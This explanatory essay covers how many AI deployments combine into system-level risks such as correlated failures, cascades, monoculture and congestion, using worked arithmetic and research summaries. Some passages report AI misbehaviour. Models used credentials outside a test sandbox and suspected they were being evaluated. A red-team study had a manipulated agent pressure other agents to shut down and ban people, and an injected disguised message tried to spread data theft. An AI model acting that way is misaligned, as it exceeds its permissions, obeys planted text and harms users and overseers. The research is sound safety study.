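# How the effects of many AI deployments combine, and how to study them between model evaluation and national strategy

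## What model tests and national strategies leave out

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) models at the same time, and some of the models' effects depend on all of those uses together. When thousands of firms give the same kind of decision to copies of one model, the outcome for their customers depends on how good the model is, whether the copies make the same mistakes, how firms and customers respond to one another, and how much of the old way of working remains. The test reports that developers publish with new models and the strategies that governments write for whole countries shape much of the public discussion of AI. The combined effects of many separate uses arise at a scale between the single model and the whole country.

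An AI *model* is a trained program, in essence a very large file of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as text, into an output. A *deployment* is one installation of a model for a purpose, together with its tools, permissions, users and the organisation around it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through tools, for instance by searching a database or sending a payment. A *population of deployments* is all the deployments considered together, whoever owns them. A *system-level effect* is an outcome of the whole population that nobody can determine by testing one deployment. This term is broader than the European Union's legal term "systemic risk", which concerns the most capable models.

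### What a model evaluation is for

A *model evaluation* is a test of what one AI model can do or tends to do. Developers usually run these tests before release and under controlled conditions, and they publish the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic, for example, published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It covers seven areas, including cybersecurity, general capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the model does what its developers and users intend).

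For biological and chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It crosses the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Experts worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert has). The biologists' median rating was 2. On two long automated virology tasks, which bear on the lower threshold, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic concluded that the model may well cross CB-1 but does not cross CB-2.

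Anthropic ran most of these evaluations in-house, but it also considers findings from outside evaluators who tested versions of the model. The purpose of this testing is to help the company judge the risk and decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but anyone can use Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted individuals and organisations get direct access to Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its capabilities had increased so much.

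OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, takes a similar approach. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose main findings the commentator thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also reports that OpenAI planned to offer the configuration with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

Testing the model itself makes sense because every copy inherits whatever the developer repairs, whereas thousands of separate users would each have to find the same fault alone. But a test predicts behaviour in use only as far as it resembles that use, and the resemblance is getting harder to secure. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately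 weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. However, the new models also stated, more often than any other recent Claude model, a suspicion that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

### What a national AI strategy is for

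Governments write AI strategies to decide what a country should build, buy and regulate. Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, find that many plans try to reproduce the same combination of computing power, chips, large general-purpose models and a generic regulatory framework. Some governments also try to constrain foreign competitors and influence developers. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and in 2023 it obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies.

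The Dutch government's autumn 2026 strategy, *Choosing AI for Everyone*, is a current example. According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the government will put €120 million into a European AI project from 2027, work out how much computing power the country needs, and plan a computing centre, or "AI factory", in Groningen. It wants to make adoption easier for small and medium-sized firms. It has chosen five priority sectors (healthcare, energy, food production, security and high tech) and is considering founding a Dutch AI safety institute.

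These are sensible subjects for a national document, and a minister can act on them. But one group of measures has an effect that is visible only across many deployments. The government plans a marketplace for validated applications and reusable components, a wider roll-out of AI tools that have worked well in government, and more joint procurement. These measures spread development costs, but they also put the same component into more organisations, so a fault in it would affect more of them. Judging whether the saving is worth the added exposure requires information about the deployments as a whole, which a budget for computing power does not contain.

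Cyprus came a little closer to collecting such facts. Its consultation draft of July 2026 would have made organisations' AI strategies part of supervisory reporting in regulated sectors, as Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus approves its AI strategy. Now it must fund it* (2026) reports. A supervisor could then have compared many firms' plans, but would still have had no record of what the systems did. The version the government approved in November creates no new legal obligations for private organisations and only encourages the larger ones to write adoption plans.

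Kerry and Mishra also recommend that governments look below the national level, at two or three priority sectors, each with its own benchmarks. Their concern is competitiveness, and a benchmark that shows whether AI makes a sector more productive may not show whether the sector's systems could fail together. But it would at least direct attention to a level at which that risk could be studied.

### An invented example: 10,000 claims agents

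In an invented example, a developer tests a new model, finds the risks acceptable and releases it. Many insurers then install a claims-handling agent that runs on this model, eventually reaching 10,000 deployments. Each agent reads incoming claims, looks up the policy, asks for missing documents and estimates the loss. It pays small claims on its own and passes larger ones, with a recommendation, to a human claims handler. All the deployments use the same model, but the payment limits, company rules, connected databases and number of staff who check the results differ from one insurer to the next.

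A claims director at one of these invented insurers could learn useful things from a system card like Anthropic's: how often the model makes up facts, how it copes with office documents, how well it resists malicious instructions that somebody has hidden in a file. From the national strategy she could learn where to find subsidies and computing power. She would look in vain in either for answers to questions like these:

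- Do the 10,000 deployments err on the same day, and on the same claims? Anthropic's card contains one faint hint. Participants in the biology exercises reported that the model kept arriving at the same design, however they prompted it. That was a different task, and it proves nothing about hail damage, but it is a reason to check.
- Do the deployments react to one another? Insurers recover money from each other after road accidents, so one company's agent may end up negotiating with another's. Garages may learn which invoices the agents approve.
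- If an agent handles a claim in minutes, does the policyholder get the money sooner, or does the case now wait for a surveyor?
- Can staff still check the agents? In Anthropic's exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, and those who did not know carried them forward. A claims handler who has approved recommendations for three years may drift from the first group into the second.
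- What happens to people who never chose the system, such as claimants, garages and the customers of insurers that use no AI?
- Who would notice? Each insurer has its own records, and a pattern that is plain across 500 companies may look like bad luck in one.

Some of these questions already arise inside a single company. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue that the usual evaluations, which concentrate on model capabilities, largely overlook how people adapt to a tool, misuse it or rely on it too much. They propose that an organisation first find out what matters to the people concerned, then turn it into things an evaluator can observe. In their example, a railway operator wants software to rank job applicants, and the questions include whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, whether employees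 lose critical skills, and whether liability shifts to frontline workers. The claims director could already use this method to evaluate her own deployment rather than just the model, which would be a real gain, but she would learn nothing about the other 9,999 deployments.

Developers consider more than single models in isolation. Anthropic's capability tests include multi-agent orchestration, in which several agents work on a job under common direction. The company also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. One of its threat models applies only to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, conditions that depend on how a system is used as much as on the model itself. The claims agents in the invented example, however, have different owners and no common direction, and no developer, insurer or ministry has the job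 of examining them as a group.

### Reasoning from the parts to the whole

The 10,000 deployments may be unsafe together even if the model and each deployment passed their tests. Assuming otherwise is the *fallacy of composition*, the inference that a whole has a property because each of its parts has it. For example, one spectator can see better by standing up, but if everyone stands, hardly anyone sees better. The inference does hold for some properties, such as being made of clay, which is true of a wall if it is true of every brick. Whether it holds for a given property depends on how the parts combine.

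Both kinds of property appear in the invented example. Suppose each deployment has, on average, one bad day in 1,000, a day on which it misjudges a large share of its claims. The expected number of bad deployments on any given day is then

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10.

This figure is an average, so it can be calculated from the individual deployments whether or not their failures are related, but the pattern of failures cannot. If the deployments fail independently, about ten fail each day, and more than thirty would almost never fail on the same day. If they all fail for one shared reason, all 10,000 fail together about once in 1,000 days, and none fail on the other days. Claims handlers could deal with the first pattern as routine work, while the second might leave a whole industry unable to pay its customers correctly. Each deployment has the same long-run record in both cases, so no amount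 of testing a single deployment would distinguish them.

The reverse mistake, the *fallacy of division*, is to infer a property of each part from a property of the whole. If total claims payments across the industry match the forecast, individual agents may still be inaccurate, since overpayments at one insurer can cancel underpayments at another. Similarly, a failure of the whole does not prove that some part was defective. Judging the whole by its parts can also be too pessimistic, since a model with a mediocre test score may do little harm in a company whose staff catch its errors.

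*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of where the reasoning goes wrong. It divides justified confidence into a claim about the system in use, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. According to the paper, the argument can fail even when the claim and the evidence are sound. Its review of 240 documented testing practices found eight underlying assumptions that agents weaken. One difficulty is that components whose outputs are valid individually may produce conflicting outputs when combined. Another is that an agent that stores memories is no longer quite the system that the testers examined, even if nobody has announced a change.

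They distinguish the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control software) and the deployed system of agents, human operators and their organisation, and they argue that some effects of the deployed system do not show up in tests of models or single agents. Their setting is command and control, so the review is not evidence of how insurers test their software. The same reasoning applies to the insurers, but in a military programme some authority decides whether to field the system and can ask for the missing argument. Each invented insurer decides only for itself, so nobody makes that decision for the 10,000 as a whole.

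To supply the argument, an investigator has to observe something larger than a model and smaller than a country, such as an organisation, a supply chain or a sector, and know what to look for. Four mechanisms can turn separate deployments into a system-level effect. In *shared failure*, many deployments fail together because they depend on the same model, data or component. In *interaction*, deployments respond to one another's actions, so an error or behaviour can spread between them. A *bottleneck* is a slower step elsewhere in the process that limits what faster tasks add to the output of a firm or an economy. In *gradual delegation*, organisations hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a defensible reason, until their staff can no longer check the work or take it back.

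## When many deployments fail for the same reason

A first description of shared failure needs three numbers: the number of deployments N, the probability p that one of them fails on a given day, and the correlation r between the failures of any two. If r is 0, the failure of one deployment doesn't change the probability that the other fails, and if r is 1, they always fail together. For the invented claims agents, N is 10,000 and p is 0.001.

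### The arithmetic of failing together

If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one deployment fails on a given day is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995,

so some insurer has a bad day practically every day. The average, Np, stays at 10 a day whatever the correlation, but the spread around it changes a great deal. If every pair of deployments has the same correlation, the variance of the daily count is

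Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r),

and its square root, the standard deviation, indicates how far a typical day lies from the average. A small r matters because it applies to every pair, and 10,000 deployments form almost 50 million pairs.

| Correlation r | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 | 99 |
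| 1 | 10 | 316 | 1 |

The last column is N divided by 1 + (N − 1)r. With a correlation of only 0.01, the failure rate of the 10,000 agents varies from day to day as much as that of 99 independent ones.

Testing a single deployment can measure only p, which is 0.001 in every row. Two insurers that compared their records would still learn little about the correlation between their failures. With r = 0.01, the chance that both have a bad day on the same date is p² + rp(1 − p), or about 11 in a million, against 1 in a million if they fail independently, so they would share a bad day roughly once in 250 years. Yet the same correlation makes the spread across the whole industry ten times as wide. Estimating the correlation requires observing many deployments over the same days.

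The correlation r does not determine how many agents fail on the worst day. Suppose that about 325 agents fail on one day in 100 and about 7 on each of the others, or that all 10,000 fail on one day in 100,000 and about 10 on each of the others. Both patterns have an average of 10 failures a day, a standard deviation of 32 and a correlation of 0.01, but the insurers could hire enough staff to handle 325 failures in a day and could hardly do so for 10,000. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies the classical result behind this example to AI models, showing that the error rates and pairwise correlations of three or more models do not determine how often they all fail at once.

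### Where the correlation comes from

A *monoculture* is a population in which many deployments rely on the same model, data or component. The claims agents are an example, since they all run on one model. If it misreads a phrase that surveyors use for hail damage, it does so at every insurer. Insurers that had chosen different models could also fail together. Developers train on overlapping collections of text, so separate models may have learned the same wrong rule. The insurers may also use the same supplier's document reader, in which case they would share its errors. If a developer replaces a shared model overnight, agents that had been working may all start to fail at the same time.

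*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the research on the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that organisations become more likely to exclude the same people when they adopt the same large model, or models trained on the same data.

The wording of instructions can also link errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a language model gets right or wrong together. Ali found no such groups when one model's answers were drawn independently. Groups did appear when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Ali studied questions rather than companies, but a prompt template that many insurers copied might have a similar effect.

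Variety in one layer of a system can also hide uniformity in another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that AI coding assistants appear to standardise style and implementation, while programmers' broader approaches remain diverse. A suggestion that is harmless in one program may become a risk when very many programs contain it.

Some failures are correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. After a hailstorm, every insurer receives difficult claims on the same afternoon, and human claims handlers would make more mistakes that day too. To find out how much a shared model adds to the correlation, an investigator therefore needs to compare its errors with those of people or of different models handling the same claims.

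### From a theorem to measured errors

The word monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately.

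If both firms use the algorithm, the second to choose must take the next name on the same list. A fresh ranking would help the second firm somewhat, because when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate is on average better than its second. Neither firm considers that the more accurately it chooses, the weaker the candidates it leaves for its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under these two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm, higher than the firms' own, at which each firm does best by using it, even though the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

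The theorem establishes that this harm is possible, but not how large it is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied systems already on the market. They used three years of results from commercial services for recognising emotions in faces, spoken commands and the sentiment of texts, with three competing services for each task and eleven datasets in total. For every item, they recorded which services failed. On one set of spoken digits, the three services erred on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with about 2.7% if their failures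 had been independent. Joint failure exceeded the rate expected under independence on all eleven datasets.

Improvements seldom helped the people whom every service failed. When one service improved, on average only 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its earlier errors. Some recordings are hard to understand, so services can be expected to fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Toups and colleagues also analysed a set of skin images, on which the outcomes from qualified dermatologists were even more uniform than those from the AI models.

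*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these measurements for large language models. It compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. Pairs from the same company or with the same basic architecture chose the same wrong answer more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

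Comparing models' shared errors with random choice can overstate how closely their failures are linked, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with how often the remaining models, when wrong, choose the same answer to that question. It still finds a link between the diversity of the models' answering processes and their correlated failures.

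*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge which of two answers is better, supports the connection between accuracy and shared error. Among the most capable judges, errors correlated at 0.42 across different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The six most capable judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so by the formula above they count as about 1.9 independent judges. When one such judge was paired with an openly downloadable model, the correlation was only 0.07, so a more diverse set of judges was available, but with somewhat less accuracy.

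Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more similar in pairs of more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. This does not really contradict Kim and colleagues, who compared far more pairs and so could detect an effect of coming from the same company, which was often small.

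A better model can therefore fail less often on average, even as the number of failures varies more from day to day. For instance, if an upgrade to the hypothetical claims agents halved p to 0.0005 but raised r from 0.01 to 0.03, the average would fall from 10 failures a day to 5, while the standard deviation would rise from 32 to 39.

Whether agreement does damage depends on what the models agree about. In a simulated market with one asset, Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models, and prices followed the true value more closely. They then gave every trader the same commentary, claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

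The correlation between two models also varies with the task, so no single r describes the pair. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For Claude and Gemini, the correlation was 0.74. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90.

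Question format also affects how often models fail together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on open-ended mathematics, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 of 330 problems, so a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably. In a separate comparison, the models never all failed the same graduate-level science question when it came with multiple-choice options. Without the options, they all failed on 10 of 79 such questions. An insurer's claims file is more like an open-ended question, which is a reason not to be reassured by multiple-choice results.

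### Wealth-management agents: shared models and shared rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage the savings of many private clients, and traces how correlation between the agents' views leads to market losses. Each client's agent forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. The view combines a part common to all AI models, a part specific to the provider and a part specific to the client.

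The risk check follows fixed rules and runs every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% sell half of them once the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak. Clients consult their agents more often after large market moves. Sales push prices down, roughly in proportion to the square root of the accumulated imbalance, and lower prices can trigger further sales.

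Kohli drew the underlying price movements from 8,312 days of real stock returns between 1990 and 2022. Kohli based the providers' market shares on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%, and took the similarity between providers from Ross and colleagues. Nobody has measured how much of the market such agents manage, so Kohli tried values from 1% to 15%, with 5% as the base case.

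The first result is what Kohli calls the *monoculture floor*. As the number of clients grows, the equivalent number of independent decision-makers approaches

1 / [(1 − h)(c + (1 − c)H)].

Here h is the client-specific share of the variation in views, c is the share of the remainder common to all providers, and H is the sum of the squared market shares, a measure of concentration. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, the result is 2.0, so millions of clients have views about as varied as those of two independent investors. Perfect diversity of providers would raise the number only to 3.5. The exact figure is less certain than the existence of a floor on the correlation between clients' views, because Kohli cites no measurement for h, and at h = 0.8 the same formula gives about 6.

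A second formula describes the forced selling, or *liquidation*. Suppose prices fall by 1%. The risk rules make agents sell, and their sales push prices down by a further κ%, which triggers another round worth κ²%, and so on. If κ is below 1, the total fall is

initial fall × 1 / (1 − κ).

The fall doubles at κ = 0.5 and becomes five times as large at κ = 0.8. At 1 or above, the sum grows without limit. The feedback κ rises with the agents' share of the market, the proportion of them that follow such rules, how strongly they react, and how much each sale moves prices.

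This formula assumes that price effects grow in proportion to sales. Under the square-root rule of the main simulation, each additional sale moves the price less than the one before, and Kohli found no share within the tested range that led to runaway selling. Kohli mainly measured loss as the five-day fall due to the agents that is exceeded only 1% of the time. This loss was 0.62% of the market's value when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. But in one harsher check, where liquidity dried up much faster under stress, one of three simulated economies collapsed.

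Concentration on a few models did not increase these market-wide losses. An agent that favours one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar views mostly move money between shares. A market-wide fall requires many agents to leave the market at the same time, and the common risk rules make them do that. Agents that checked risk continuously and traded immediately produced about 1.5 to 1.9 times the loss of a traditional automated adviser that had identical views but reviewed its clients monthly.

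But concentration did matter when only one provider passed on false information. The peak fall was 1.05% when that provider had 80% of agents, and 0.19% when it was one of ten providers of equal size. When the false information reached every provider, their market shares made almost no difference.

Kohli also argues that similar views crowd investors into the same individual shares and that a diversity of models would help. The evidence for this remedy is weaker. More diverse providers reduced the relative price distortions between shares by 5% when agents held strong views and by an insignificant 1% in the base case. Making advice more personal reduced them by 15% and 10%, respectively.

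Kohli then compared remedies in paired simulations, which used the same price histories, clients and views. In the table, client welfare is the yearly return after trading costs, minus a penalty for risk.

| Remedy tested by Kohli | Change in market-wide loss | Change in client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Much more personal views | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
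| Strong random noise in each view | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different settings for the risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| Daily limit on agents' trading after heavy flows | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
| Spread trades, different settings and daily limit | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

Using different settings worked best when every agent reacted to volatility, but spreading the trades out helped more when every agent reacted to accumulated losses. Adding ten providers and more personal advice to the combined remedy did not reduce losses further.

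In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that held 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.58 percentage points. With the combined remedy, they deepened it by 2.52 points. In a replay of the slower 2008 decline, the agents made the final low slightly less deep, because they had sold early and bought back.

Kohli also looked for a warning sign of losses across 240 simulated economies. An index combining the agents' total trading, market volatility and price impact explained 56% of the variation in later losses (on a logarithmic scale), while the concentration of providers explained none. Platforms could supply the trading totals without revealing any client's trades.

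These results come from one simulation by one author. The agents follow programmed rules and are not language models, the 20 shares are all in large American companies, and other investors appear only through their effect on prices. In a real market, traders who anticipated the selling could make it milder or worse. The percentages are therefore weak forecasts for real markets, but the distinction between shared judgement and shared reaction is better supported, because the model contains both and Kohli varied them separately.

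Suppose every insurer's claims agent stops automatic payments when claims exceed three times their usual number. This is a sensible precaution for one insurer, but after a hailstorm thousands of insurers would stop paying automatically on the same day. Replacing half of the models with a competitor's would not help if the new agents had the same threshold.

### What a common standard is worth

A shared model also has advantages that the variance formula leaves out. Once somebody finds the hail error, the developer can correct it at 10,000 deployments in one night. The error may also be easier to find. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the cause of discrimination in hiring is easier to trace when every firm uses one algorithm than when firms use a mixture, because the single algorithm's ranking leads directly to the outcome.

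They also argue that a shared algorithm need not shut more people out, contrary to a common objection. If three candidates compete for two jobs, one goes without whether or not the firms share a ranking. With random rankings, each candidate's risk is one in three in both cases. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers.

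The argument depends on a fixed number of jobs, but the number of valid claims that insurers reject isn't fixed. If the shared model wrongly refuses hail claims, other claimants don't necessarily gain. Kim and colleagues found a similar contrast when they counted interviews instead of jobs. They considered 20 firms that each interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would have gotten no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

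Hedden and Raghavan take the objection that a monoculture wastes information more seriously, because different algorithms can correct one another's errors. They suggest that one combined algorithm could in principle preserve this benefit, but they doubt that it is practical. Chen's measurements give this doubt some support. Majority votes among three models of unequal quality were on average less accurate than the best of the three, and voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong.

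Insurers could instead keep the common model and stagger its updates. If the developer sent each update to 100 of the 10,000 hypothetical agents a week before the rest, a fault that became apparent within that week would reach only 1% of the deployments. However, fixes would also reach the other 9,900 agents a week late. That delay is tolerable when the fix is for clumsy summaries, but dangerous when it closes a security hole that attackers already know about.

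## When deployments affect one another

Deployments can fail together without interacting, but they also affect one another directly. An agent that works well alone may fail, or behave quite differently, because of something another agent did.

### How one output becomes another's input

In the invented example, suppose that customers of two insurers crash into each other. The first insurer's agent estimates the repair cost, pays its customer and demands the money from the second insurer. The second insurer's agent pays and saves the amount in its record of usual repair prices. The next week, the second agent uses that record to estimate the cost of repairing a similar car and sends a demand to a third insurer. That demand is based partly on the first agent's estimate, though nobody at the third insurer has heard of the original accident.

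Agents can also affect one another without sending messages. They may use the same resource, such as a booking system for surveyors, or watch the same public information, such as a price list.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos* that the language model behind an agent receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence in a garage's invoice could therefore act as an order to the insurer's agent.

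Contact between agents can have four quite different results:

- **Spreading error:** a wrong output from one agent leads others into mistakes of their own.
- **Congestion:** many agents use the same limited resource in a way that would be harmless for one of them, and together they overload it.
- **Tacit collusion:** competitors' agents keep prices high, or payouts low, by watching and matching one another, without any agreement.
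- **Unplanned cooperation:** agents start to work together although nobody arranged it, which may be useful or harmful.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The right remedy depends on the type of failure. Better communication may fix miscoordination, but a private channel between competitors makes collusion easier.

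### How far an error spreads

A *cascade* is a failure or behaviour that spreads from one deployment to others. Its *branching ratio*, R, is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. Those R failures cause R² more on average, then R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

Kohli's formula for rounds of forced selling is the same sum, with price falls in place of failures.

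Suppose a claims agent on a bad day sends wrong repair prices to eight other agents, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging many of its own claims as a result. Each failure then directly causes an average of R = 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 more, and these can cause others, so one initial failure leads to an average of five in total, including itself. On an average day, 50 of the 10,000 agents would have a bad day, rather than ten.

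| R | Average total from one failure | Failures a day, from 10 initial ones | Initial failures that cause no others | Standard deviation of the total from one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 61% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 41% | 30 |

The last two columns also require assuming that the number of failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent events with a constant average rate. Under that assumption, almost half of the initial failures at R = 0.8 cause no others, while a few lead to dozens.

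When R is near 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the average total. If each failing agent sent its prices to nine others instead of eight, R would be 0.9 and the average total would double from five to ten. A plausibility check that halved the 10% chance to 5% would reduce R from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average total to about 1.7. The insurers could prevent most of the failures this way without making any agent better at judging claims. A tester could estimate the 10% by feeding wrong prices to a single agent, but could not find the number of recipients that way, because it depends on which insurers' systems are connected.

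The formula assumes that R stays constant throughout the cascade and that there is no saturation, meaning that agents still able to fail never run low. Both assumptions are reasonable for a cascade of five among 10,000 agents, but less so for a long one. R rises once an error reaches an insurer with many connections, and falls once staff notice the error. Saturation can occur because an agent that has already failed cannot fail again on the same day.

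If R is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value, and a real cascade can grow until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it. But many cascades end early by chance. At R = 1.2, under the same Poisson assumption, about 69% would die out. A few harmless incidents are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

In a daily count, a cascade can look like a shared failure, since both put many failures on the same date. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to examine the order of events. In a cascade, agents fail after they receive a bad output from another agent. Cutting the connection protects agents that the cascade has not yet reached, but it does not fix a fault that all the agents already have.

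### How readily agents believe one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment relevant to one of the two factors in R, the chance that an agent accepts a false input. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, that depended on conditions it could not observe. Four scripted "scouts" each reported part of the facts, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener's instructions included no warning that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

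As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. The experiment covers only one link, because the listener passed nothing on to other agents.

Distrust also has drawbacks. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts that should have decided the matter were split among individual agents. The agents held a discussion and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

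The groups therefore had the information they needed but failed to use it. Anthropic points to similar results with people, whose discussions tend to converge on what everyone already knows. Making agents more sceptical of everyone would protect them against the lying scout, but would also make them less likely to listen to the one colleague who knows better.

### Deliberate attempts to corrupt agents

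*Agents of Chaos* examines what happens when people try to corrupt agents that can communicate with one another. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents, two running on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. Each agent had its own virtual computer, memory files and chat account, and could use email and edit its own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

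One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash, which he did not own, to write a "constitution" for the chat server with him and to keep a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules of behaviour. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server when asked to enforce a list of bans that the researcher had planted. Ash shared the link with a second agent without being asked, which exposed that agent to the same manipulation, although the case describes no harmful act by the second agent.

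An attempt to start something like a computer worm failed. A researcher asked an agent to publish a disguised message that told other agents to send data to an outside address and spread false news. The agent decoded the message and refused to publish it. It also refused when the researcher hid the instructions in an image.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not estimating failure rates. Their many cases prove that these failures can happen, but not how common they are, because the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt to find one. People also initiated most of the agents' actions, and the functions that should have let agents act on a schedule often broke down. With only six agents, the study also could not show how far an error would spread among thousands. Based on the constitution case, the claims director could still check whether anyone outside the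 company can change a text that her agent treats as instructions.

### Congestion and conflict

Congestion can arise even when no agent has made an error. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Each agent set up programs that checked up to 30 times a second whether its job could run, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

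Copies of one model are prone to this because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In a programming exercise where 30 agents started at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their line of work. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different instructions and histories and run on different models.

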